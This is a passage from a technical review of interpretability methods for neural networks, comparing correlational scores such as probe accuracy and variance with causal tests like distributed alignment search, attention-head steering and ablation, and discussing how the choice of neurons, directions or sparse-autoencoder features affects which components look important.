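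High probe accuracy does not show that anything downstream uses the information the probe reads. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) report an extreme case in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Before training a network, they could read one of its 32 input bits from its last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The information had passed through several layers of random weights, and the network had not yet learned to use it.

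Hayne and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. Their probes did well at identifying a class from groups of units that respond strongly to it, but also from groups that respond more strongly to other classes. Low activation in the second kind of group is good evidence for the class, yet removing those units did not affect the network's ability to recognise it.

A probe's weights can also mislead. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) repeats a warning from Haufe and colleagues that a feature with a large weight doesn't necessarily carry the signal. Suppose one neuron's activation is the signal plus noise, and another's is the same noise alone. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both neurons weights of equal size. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights would therefore place the pure-noise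 neuron as high as the one with the signal.

Researchers can also train a probe to predict the network's output instead of a concept in the input. Even then, the components that help the prediction may not be the ones that affect the output. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) gives two examples. If neuron 1 drives neuron 2 and neuron 2 drives the output, then neuron 1 adds nothing to a probe that already has neuron 2, even though changing neuron 1 would change the output. If instead a hidden variable drives both neurons and the output, both neurons can improve the prediction without affecting the output.

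### Two features, equally used, with unequal variance

Principal component analysis ranks directions in activation space by how much the activations vary along them. Researchers often keep the top few and drop the rest, assuming that the features that matter most account for most of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues tested this assumption in networks where they knew how much each feature mattered.

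They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 bits to give two answers, each through its own output:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2.$$

The easy feature was the value of one bit. The hard one was the parity of four others, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The remaining 27 bits were noise. By the end of training, the network computed both features correctly on every test example, so it had to represent both, and neither was more important to the task.

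To measure how strongly the network represented a feature $f$, they predicted the activations $\phi$ of the last hidden layer from the feature's value and calculated the share of variance explained,

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f - \phi \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2},$$

where $\phi$ has its average subtracted and $W_f$ is the best linear fit. The easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. Its variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

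With only the top two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard feature. A plot of the top two showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. From the plot alone, a researcher might conclude that the network computes a single bit. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature moved to still lower-ranked components.

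They also checked that the network used the directions they had found. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted when it was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could flip the network's answer for that feature on every test example without changing the other answer, except with extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change than flipping the answer for the easy one.

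A simple calculation shows why low variance and a large effect can go together. Suppose the activations for the easy feature's two values lie 4 units apart, and those for the hard feature's two values lie 1 unit apart. If each value occurs half the time, a gap of $d$ contributes $d^2/4$ to the variance, so the features contribute 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16 to 1. For the two outputs to be equally confident, the output must be four times as sensitive to the hard feature's direction. A change of 1 unit then does as much there as a change of 4 units does along the easy direction. (The numbers are invented.)

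Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A parity also has more possible encodings than a single bit, so the team counted variance explained by any pattern of the four relevant bits. On this measure, the gap disappeared when the hard feature was trained first, and in some cases it slightly reversed.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, features reported earlier generally explained more variance. When the team trained transformers on English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. A researcher who used variance to find the components that determine whether the model writes "is" or "are"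 could therefore easily miss them.

The bias doesn't always favour simple features. Image classifiers without residual connections (which add a block's input to its output) represented colour most strongly, and colour was the easiest feature to learn. ResNets, which have these connections, represented shape most strongly, although it was the hardest to learn. But when the images contained three objects instead of one, both designs represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. In the bit experiments, networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. So researchers can't correct for the bias by simply giving complex features more credit.

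The same problem may affect the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs learn by minimising squared reconstruction error, and high-variance features account for most of that error. Lampinen and colleagues warn that SAEs may therefore miss other features that the model needs.

### Attention heads and layers in language models

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) compared what is readable with what is useful in much larger models. They looked for attention heads they could steer to improve a model's answers to maths problems when it was told to answer directly. They recorded every head's output at the end of each prompt and labelled the prompt by whether the model answered correctly. Each head's "correctness" direction was the difference between its average outputs for correct and incorrect answers. Correctness was readable from many heads, so they had to decide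 which ones to steer.

An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), chooses the heads with the highest probe accuracy. COMPASS instead scores each head by

$$s = \langle W_U^{\top}\Delta p,\; W_O\,\sigma\,\theta \rangle.$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's correctness direction and $\sigma$ is the spread of its outputs along that direction. The matrix $W_O$ writes the head's output into the residual stream, and $W_U$ converts the stream into logits. The vector $\Delta p$ contains, for each token, the difference between how often it begins a correct answer and how often it begins an incorrect one. The score therefore measures how far a typical change in the head's output directly pushes the model towards tokens that begin correct answers.

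Both methods steered eight heads along directions computed in the same way. These are the resulting percentage accuracies on three sets of maths problems.

| Model and problem set | No steering | Heads chosen by probe accuracy (ITI) | Heads chosen by output effect (COMPASS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
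| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

Steering the most readable heads made the model worse in eight of the nine cases. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the scoring rule, because ITI could choose heads from any layer, while COMPASS used only a band of late layers that the team had selected on separate problems. Dutta and colleagues don't report a fairer test, which would steer the heads with the highest probe accuracy within that band. They did steer eight random heads from the band. In that experiment, Llama scored 41.1% on MATH-500 with the random heads, 45.0% with the chosen heads and 40.8% without steering. So the choice of heads matters within the band too, though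 the gap between random and chosen heads is only about 20 problems out of 500.

The direction may also have less to do with correctness than its name suggests. Llama's correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", while incorrect ones tended to begin with a dollar sign. After steering, the models usually wrote a short derivation before giving the answer. The chosen heads may improve accuracy mainly by making the model write out its working. That would still be a causal effect, but a probe trained to predict correct answers wouldn't identify the heads that produce it.

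Similar evidence exists for the choice of layer. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examines how language models represent the size of numbers, using 26 values from 1 to 1,000. In the second half of Llama-3-8B's layers, the distances between activations had rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with the differences between the numbers' logarithms. A researcher who wanted to change how the model compares numbers might well start with those layers.

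Cacioli then asked the model which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", and shifted its activations along a direction that tracked numerical size. At layer 5, where the pattern was much weaker, this changed the answer probabilities 4.07 times as much as shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the ratio was 1.22. The two layers tested in Mistral-7B differed much less, with ratios of 2.85 at an early layer and 2.29 at the layer with the strongest pattern.

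This evidence is only suggestive. Even at layer 5, the average shift in probability was only 2.8 percentage points. Cacioli ran the analysis as an exploratory follow-up, after the planned version had used questions so easy that the models almost always got them right. The paper also gives two different values for the absolute effect at layer 23, 0.001 and 0.011. Late layers may also use numerical size along other directions or nonlinearly, which this intervention wouldn't detect.

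Probe accuracy couldn't have helped choose a layer in this study. The probe used 4,096 activation values to fit 26 numbers, so it fitted them perfectly at every layer.

### When a correlational score is a fair first filter

A correlational score is most useful when the concept it measures matches the output a researcher wants to explain. Selectivity for beds gives some information about accuracy on bedrooms but very little about accuracy on all 365 kinds of place. Comparing scores is also more reliable within a layer than across layers. Hayne and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed their pattern partly by pooling layers with different levels of activity and selectivity. Even the COMPASS score, which includes the direct effect on the output, doesn't rank heads reliably across layers.

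The filter should also keep many more components than the researcher expects to need. In AlexNet, keeping the most selective quarter of a layer's units would usually keep the group that did the most damage. Measuring the effects of the units kept would then show that about three quarters of them do much less damage.

Later measurements cannot recover a component that the filter has removed, and a filter can remove components that affect the answer, as Lampinen's parity feature shows. If the four bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then every bit is 1 half the time whether the parity is odd or even. Each bit's selectivity for the parity is therefore zero, and a probe given any three of them can do no better than chance. Yet flipping any one bit always flips the parity. Components that act only in combination can look irrelevant in the same way, and a ranking by variance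 can make components that carry a low-variance feature look irrelevant too.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest a way to turn a selectivity score into a claim that an experiment could refute. If a network relies on single neurons that detect curves, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. If the network instead relies on curve detection spread across many neurons, removing the corresponding direction should lower that accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

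## Choosing between neurons, directions and learned features

Before ranking components by selectivity, variance or causal contribution, a researcher has to choose which components to rank. The same activations can be broken down into neurons, arbitrary directions or SAE features. A single strong component in one breakdown can appear as hundreds of weak ones in another, so this choice often determines the result of the ranking.

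### Features as directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If plurality is such a direction, the residual stream at "parents" contains some multiple of it, and a later layer can compute that multiple with a dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. This matters for selecting components because rotating or stretching the activations can preserve their information but change how the components rank.

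Templeton and colleagues combine the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features as directions, with the *superposition hypothesis*, that networks use nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than the space has dimensions. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular. But two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so far more directions fit if they may overlap slightly. This overlap makes features interfere with each other. If one feature has strength 10 and its direction has a cosine of 0.04 with another feature's direction, the dot product with the second direction is 0.4 even when the second feature is absent. The interference stays small as long as only a few features are active at once.

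When a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, and one feature may involve many neurons. A list of the most active neurons then mixes several features and may include only some of the neurons involved in each.

### Why size depends on the coordinates

Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 4. In neuron coordinates, the activation vector is (3, 4), and its larger component is 4. Rotating the coordinates so that the first axis points along (0.6, 0.8) changes nothing in the network, but the same vector becomes (5, 0), with one nonzero component, of size 5.

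The effect grows with the number of neurons. Suppose a network spreads a feature evenly over 100 neurons, so that the feature's direction is a vector of 100 entries of 0.1. When the feature has strength 10, each neuron has an activation of 1 and adds 0.1 to the projection onto that direction, so any ten neurons contribute 10% of the projection. If the feature raises the margin by 5, ablating ten of its neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, while ablating the direction lowers it by 5. In a ranking by activation, an unrelated neuron with an activation of 2 would also place above all 100.

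Causal contribution, like size, depends on the choice of coordinates. If the two neurons in the earlier activation (3, 4) have weights of 0.2 and 0.1 in the margin, they contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to it. In the rotated coordinates, the first component contributes 1.0 and the second contributes 0. The total is the same, but it now comes from one component instead of two moderately important ones.

Stretching the coordinates causes a further problem. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument, which draws on work by Park and colleagues. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a final vector $\lambda$, which depends on the prompt, and an output vector $\gamma$, which depends on the token. For any invertible matrix $A$,

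$$\lambda^\top \gamma = (A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma),$$

so we can transform all the final vectors and compensate in the output vectors without changing a single prediction. In the example, doubling the first coordinate and halving its weight turns the activation into (6, 4) and the weights into (0.1, 0.1). The shares of the margin are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the first coordinate is now the larger one.

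The same stretch changes angles. It turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Lengths and angles therefore depend on the chosen metric, the rule for measuring them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20 between detection and intervention directions, but this value would be different under another metric.

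Park and colleagues proposed the *causal inner product*, which makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this puts probing and steering in the same geometry. Only the final vector can be stretched without changing the model's output at all, provided the weights that read it are adjusted to compensate. Earlier in a transformer, the normalisation steps depend on ordinary length, so stretching the residual stream would generally change the computation, even where a rotation would not.

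### Where individual neurons are a natural choice

Inside an MLP, rotating the activations can change the result, even if we rotate them back afterwards, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −4) by 90 degrees, we get (4, 3), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −4) instead of (3, 0). The neurons' axes therefore matter to the computation, and such a set of axes is called a *privileged basis*.

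Unlike the MLP's hidden layer, the residual stream has no activation function acting on each coordinate, although training can still single out some coordinates, as massive activations show. This difference affects what "neuron" should mean in a circuit. Many earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which is added to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before the layer multiplies them by its output weights.

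They compared MLP activations with MLP outputs on the subject–verb agreement benchmark in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they scored every component on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs, even though each layer has more activations (14,336) than outputs (4,096).

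Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference. The example of the 100 neurons shows how it could. An MLP neuron's contribution counts as one component before the output weights but can count as thousands after them, because the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream usually has nonzero entries in thousands of coordinates.

The change also made neuron circuits nearly as small as circuits of SAE features, which had needed far fewer components than circuits of MLP outputs. Switching to RelP, another gradient-based attribution method, closed the remaining gap. MLP activations also gave relatively small circuits when the team scored components without comparison prompts. Results from two Gemma 2 models supported these conclusions.

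The main evidence comes from short, regular sentences about one grammatical rule, so other behaviours may need many more neurons. A small circuit can also be hard to read. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the team used attribution to select 257 neurons, then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

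### Learning a direction from a hypothesis

If a feature may lie along any direction, a researcher can search for that direction instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. It then searches for a subspace where swapping the contents between two prompts changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

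Let $h$ be the activation on the prompt we want to change and $h'$ the activation at the same place on another prompt. The columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The intervention is

$$\hat h = h + PP^\top(h' - h),$$

where $PP^\top$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. If the subspace is a single direction $d$, this becomes $h + (d^\top h' - d^\top h)\,d$. Everything perpendicular to $d$ keeps its original value.

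To find $P$, the researcher works out the answer $c_k$ that the hypothesis predicts after each exchange. For "The parents" with the number taken from "The teacher", that answer is "is". The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts $P$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p\,(c_k \mid x_k, \hat h_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the same loss for a more general version that allows any invertible change of coordinates. The usual test score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the percentage of exchanges on new prompts that produce the predicted answer.

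DAS can find information that no single component carries on its own. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used it to look for a variable in GPT-2 small that records whether the repeated name came first or second in the Mary-and-John task. One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0) reached about 70% accuracy. When they trained a direction on the output of each attention head in that layer separately, accuracy was 0% for every head. Accuracy stayed below 20% for the two most important heads together and rose as they added the remaining heads.

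A head can score 0% and still have an effect, because accuracy counts only the answers that flip, and a head may move the margin only part of the way to a flip. But a researcher who ranked the heads by this score would have had no basis for choosing among them.

### How the choices compare on a benchmark

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a track for finding hypothesised variables, which compares five ways of dividing up a hidden vector. The simplest method exchanges the whole vector. Three others train a mask that keeps or drops individual coordinates, principal components or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions.

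One hypothesis was that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first working out the correct option's position and then looking up its letter. If so, swapping in the position from another question should make the model give the letter at that position in the original question. Another test swapped a city's continent, which should change the model's answer to a question about the continent but not to one about the country or language.

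These are some of the accuracies in percent, averaged over layers.

| Model and variable | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, answer position in science questions | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, answer position in science questions | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, answer position in questions about colours | 78 | 57 | 65 | 56 | 49 |
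| Gemma-2 2B, continent of a city | 75 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, carried digit in addition | 52 | 52 | 47 | 41 | 35 |

DAS had the best average for nearly every variable. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising because DAS is the only method that uses the hypothesis to construct its features as well as to select them. Its lead is smaller at the best layer. For the answer letter in science questions, DAS reached 94% at its best layer in Gemma, but exchanging the whole vector reached 100%.

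SAE features did worse than ordinary coordinates in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, task and variable with scores for both, equally well in one, and one point better in one. The benchmark calls any coordinate of a hidden vector a neuron. These were coordinates of the residual stream, so the result is separate from Arora's finding about MLP neurons, and more surprising because the stream's coordinates have no special status. However, the accuracy score doesn't depend on how many coordinates or features the mask keeps, so a large set of coordinates can score as well as a small set of SAE features and still be much harder to interpret.

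The carried digit was hard for every method, and in Gemma the results were no better than chance. The models may not compute a carry as a separate variable, or they may represent it nonlinearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) covers a follow-up competition in which some later methods scored higher than DAS.

### A direction can work without being used

Because DAS selects directions by their effect, it can find one that changes the output even though the model doesn't normally use it. Suppose the activations on two prompts differ by (2, 0), and nothing later in the model uses the first coordinate. Changing the second coordinate would change the margin by 3 per unit, but its value is the same on both prompts.

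Patching the whole activation moves only the first coordinate, so the margin doesn't change. Patching along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ does change it. The difference (2, 0) has a projection of $\sqrt2$ onto this direction, and $\sqrt2$ times the direction is (1, 1), so the patch moves both coordinates by 1 and changes the margin by 3. The patch has an effect because it converts a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, which affects the margin.

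Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In general, the direction is

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}),$$

where the activations vary along the disconnected part but no later component responds to it, and later components would respond to the dormant part but it barely varies. MLPs offer many opportunities for such a mixture. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 activations and 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

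They trained DAS directions for name position in the Mary-and-John task in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found contributes little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin on sentences with new names and templates. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference between the names, and a negative number means it became more confident in the right one.

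| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect disappeared when its disconnected part was removed, and patching the whole activation did not push the model toward the wrong name. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. After the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, its activations still contained a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. Such an effect is therefore poor evidence that the layer has learned anything about name position.

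A similar pattern appeared for facts. In GPT-2 XL, some directions in MLPs made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the disconnected part of those directions eliminated the effect.

### The reply and the present state of the dispute

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They show that removing the disconnected part can also rule out a direction that everyone accepts. In their example, a small network from Makelov's own paper turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$, so the third neuron carries the signal.

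Patching that neuron's value from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of the neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is disconnected, because raising the third value and lowering the second by half as much leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that direction gives an output of only 1.8, so by this test the correct neuron loses 80% of its effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that inputs will usually cause some variation in directions that the later weights map to zero, and that this is normal in distributed representations.

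Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in this small network are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the suspect direction and the third neuron. In a real transformer, they argue, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. So the two sides partly disagree about whether the boundaries between a model's components should matter when interpreting a direction.

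The objection weakens the evidence from the 13.5% result but not from the −8% result, because patching the whole MLP doesn't involve separating connected parts from disconnected ones.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the search for an MLP direction failed, because the direction it found flipped only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that an effect of this size still matters, because three such components could flip the answer together. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return one particular answer.

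Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why DAS tends to find such directions. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, they prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole activation, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the example above, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes the margin by 3 and the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ changes it by −3, so the whole activation has an effect of 0.

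If $\Delta$ is the difference in activations and $w$ is the gradient of the margin, the largest first-order effect of any single direction on one pair of prompts is

$$\tfrac12\left(w^\top\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right).$$

In the example this is ½(0 + 3 × 2) = 3, so $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has the largest possible effect. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect will select this direction.

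Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, directions trained with the standard loss usually had larger effects than the whole activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction changed the answer to a movie-review prompt three times as much as the whole activation did. Most of this excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, making the effect of the whole activation the training target.

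In six smaller models, patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect at 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence position. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a significant effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. Even so, an effect found by DAS is weak evidence that the model uses the activation at that layer and position.

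Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation next to that of any learned direction. They measure the whole activation's effect alone and together with another region of the same layer, since a region may matter only in combination with another. The comparison can't settle every case. The residual-stream direction that Makelov's team considers faithful also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the small network, the suspect direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the proposed variable.

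Further evidence has to come from the components before and after the direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that their residual-stream direction receives output from the heads known to signal name position, and that it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the heads that read this signal. They consider the residual stream safer for this kind of search because every earlier update at that token passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) takes another precaution by choosing subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, rather than those with the largest effects.

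Choosing neurons instead of learned directions doesn't guarantee realistic activations either. Suppose the natural activations for some class lie within a distance $r$ of the origin. Patching the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside that range, about 1.41$r$ from the origin. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations with several common interventions, including DAS and SAE reconstructions. They consider these harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, and misleading if it activates a mechanism that is normally inactive. Such a mechanism may be useful to a researcher who wants to change an output, but it can't support a claim about how the model normally produces one.

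### What sparse autoencoders add to the problem

SAEs don't require a hypothesis about which variable to look for, which is a large advantage over DAS when a researcher doesn't know how a behaviour works. But SAE features come from a separate training run, and that run affects which components the researcher can select.

Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert v_i\rVert,$$

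where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features. Both terms measure ordinary length, so stretching the coordinates could lead the autoencoder to learn different features. The size of the dictionary matters too. From the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the team trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In the largest, roughly 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the number of usable candidates was much smaller than the dictionary's size suggests.

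A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Suppose a small dictionary has a plural-noun feature that adds 2.0 to the margin on every plural prompt. A larger one might replace it with ten features for different kinds of plural noun, each adding 2.0 on a different tenth of the prompts. Each then adds 0.2 on average, so a feature that adds 0.3 on every prompt ranks above all ten. A researcher who keeps only the top feature would now miss the plural-noun features, even though the model hasn't changed.

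In *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. For example, an autoencoder might learn a feature for the word "parents" whose direction includes plurality. The general plural feature could then be zero on "The parents" but active on most other plural nouns. Ablating the general feature would have no effect on this prompt, even if the model uses plurality to choose "are". A feature can therefore be active in fewer cases than its label implies. Arora and colleagues cite splitting and absorption among their reasons for working with neurons.

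An SAE can leave a large part of the activation unreconstructed. Templeton's reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could lie outside them. That share doesn't measure how much of a behaviour is missing, since Lampinen's experiments showed that a low-variance feature can be just as important to the output as a high-variance one.

The dictionary has no features for the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. Like Marks and colleagues, Arora and colleagues treated this remainder as a single component, which could enter an SAE circuit if its attribution score was high enough. This can keep the circuit faithful, but it combines everything the autoencoder missed into one vector. If the remainder has a high score, part of the mechanism is probably outside the dictionary, and finding that part requires neurons, a learned direction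 or a better autoencoder.

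## Choosing the comparison prompt and the replacement value

After deciding between neurons, directions and SAE features, a researcher has to choose what value to give each one in place of its own. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on "The parents" and 3.5 on "The parent", and adds 0.4 to the margin per unit of activation. Its average over a balanced set of singular and plural prompts is 4.25. (The numbers are invented.)

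| Replacement on "The parents" | New activation | Fall in the margin | What the fall measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.0 | everything the neuron adds |
| Mean of the balanced set | 4.25 | 0.3 | its departure from the average |
| Value from a random prompt in the set | 5 or 3.5 | 0 or 0.6 | information specific to this prompt |
| Value from "The parent" | 3.5 | 0.6 | the difference between a plural and a singular subject |

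All four results are correct, but they measure different effects. The neuron adds 1.4 to the same margin on "The parent", so most of the drop under zero ablation does not depend on whether the subject is singular or plural.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these interventions on one scale. If a component has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its matched partner, with midpoint $\bar a$, then replacing it with $v$ gives it the dose

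$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\bar a - v)}{a' - a}.$$

The original value has a dose of 1, the partner's value has a dose of −1, and the midpoint has a dose of 0. In the example, a value of zero has a dose of −5.7. Zeroing the neuron therefore moves it in the same direction as changing the subject to singular, but more than three times as far.

### Zero and the mean

Zero ablation is the simplest choice because it needs no second prompt or reference set. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Zero is an ordinary value for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens. Components with a large, steady output, such as massive activations, may never be near zero, so ranking by zero ablation favours them.

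*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) suggests that zeroing an irrelevant component can also push later, relevant ones outside their normal range. In its experiments, circuits needed more components to perform well when all other components were set to zero than when they were set to their means.

Mean ablation keeps the steady part of the output and removes only the variation around it. The result depends on the reference set used to compute the mean. If the set in the example contained only plural subjects, the neuron's mean would be 5 and ablation would change nothing. The mean can also be a value the neuron never takes, such as 4.25 for a neuron that is always near 5 or near 3.5.

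Sometimes it hardly matters whether the replacement value is zero or the mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of maths problems by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means. One likely reason is that many attention activations are centred on zero, as Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. For the minority that aren't, they proposed using the most common value. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero.

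In other cases the mean is the worse choice. Morcos and colleagues found that zeroing channels in their image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting each channel to its mean. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean-ablating heads that emerged during training for reasoning lowered performance by nearly the same amount as mean-ablating heads already in the base model, from about 60 to about 50.

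### Twelve neurons that pass the usual tests

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of how zero ablation can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz zeroed each neuron in two layers individually at the last token of the prompt. The final group contained the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by a gradient-based estimate.

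Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin between the two letters by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers did almost nothing. Yavuz then measured the effect of zeroing each of the 4,096 subsets and found that it was almost exactly the sum of the neurons' separate effects ($R^2$ = 0.99). The ranking of subsets by effect stayed nearly the same on rephrased questions, and zeroing the same twelve neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

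These results don't show that the neurons help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less, even when the correct letter in the other question was different. Mean ablation had no effect either. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12, so there was almost nothing specific to the question to remove.

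The model still depends on these neurons, probably because they provide a steady signal that later components need to express the answer strongly. They can't simply be favouring one letter, because that would help when the letter was correct and hurt when it wasn't. Choosing neurons by their zero-ablation effect makes such neurons easy to find.

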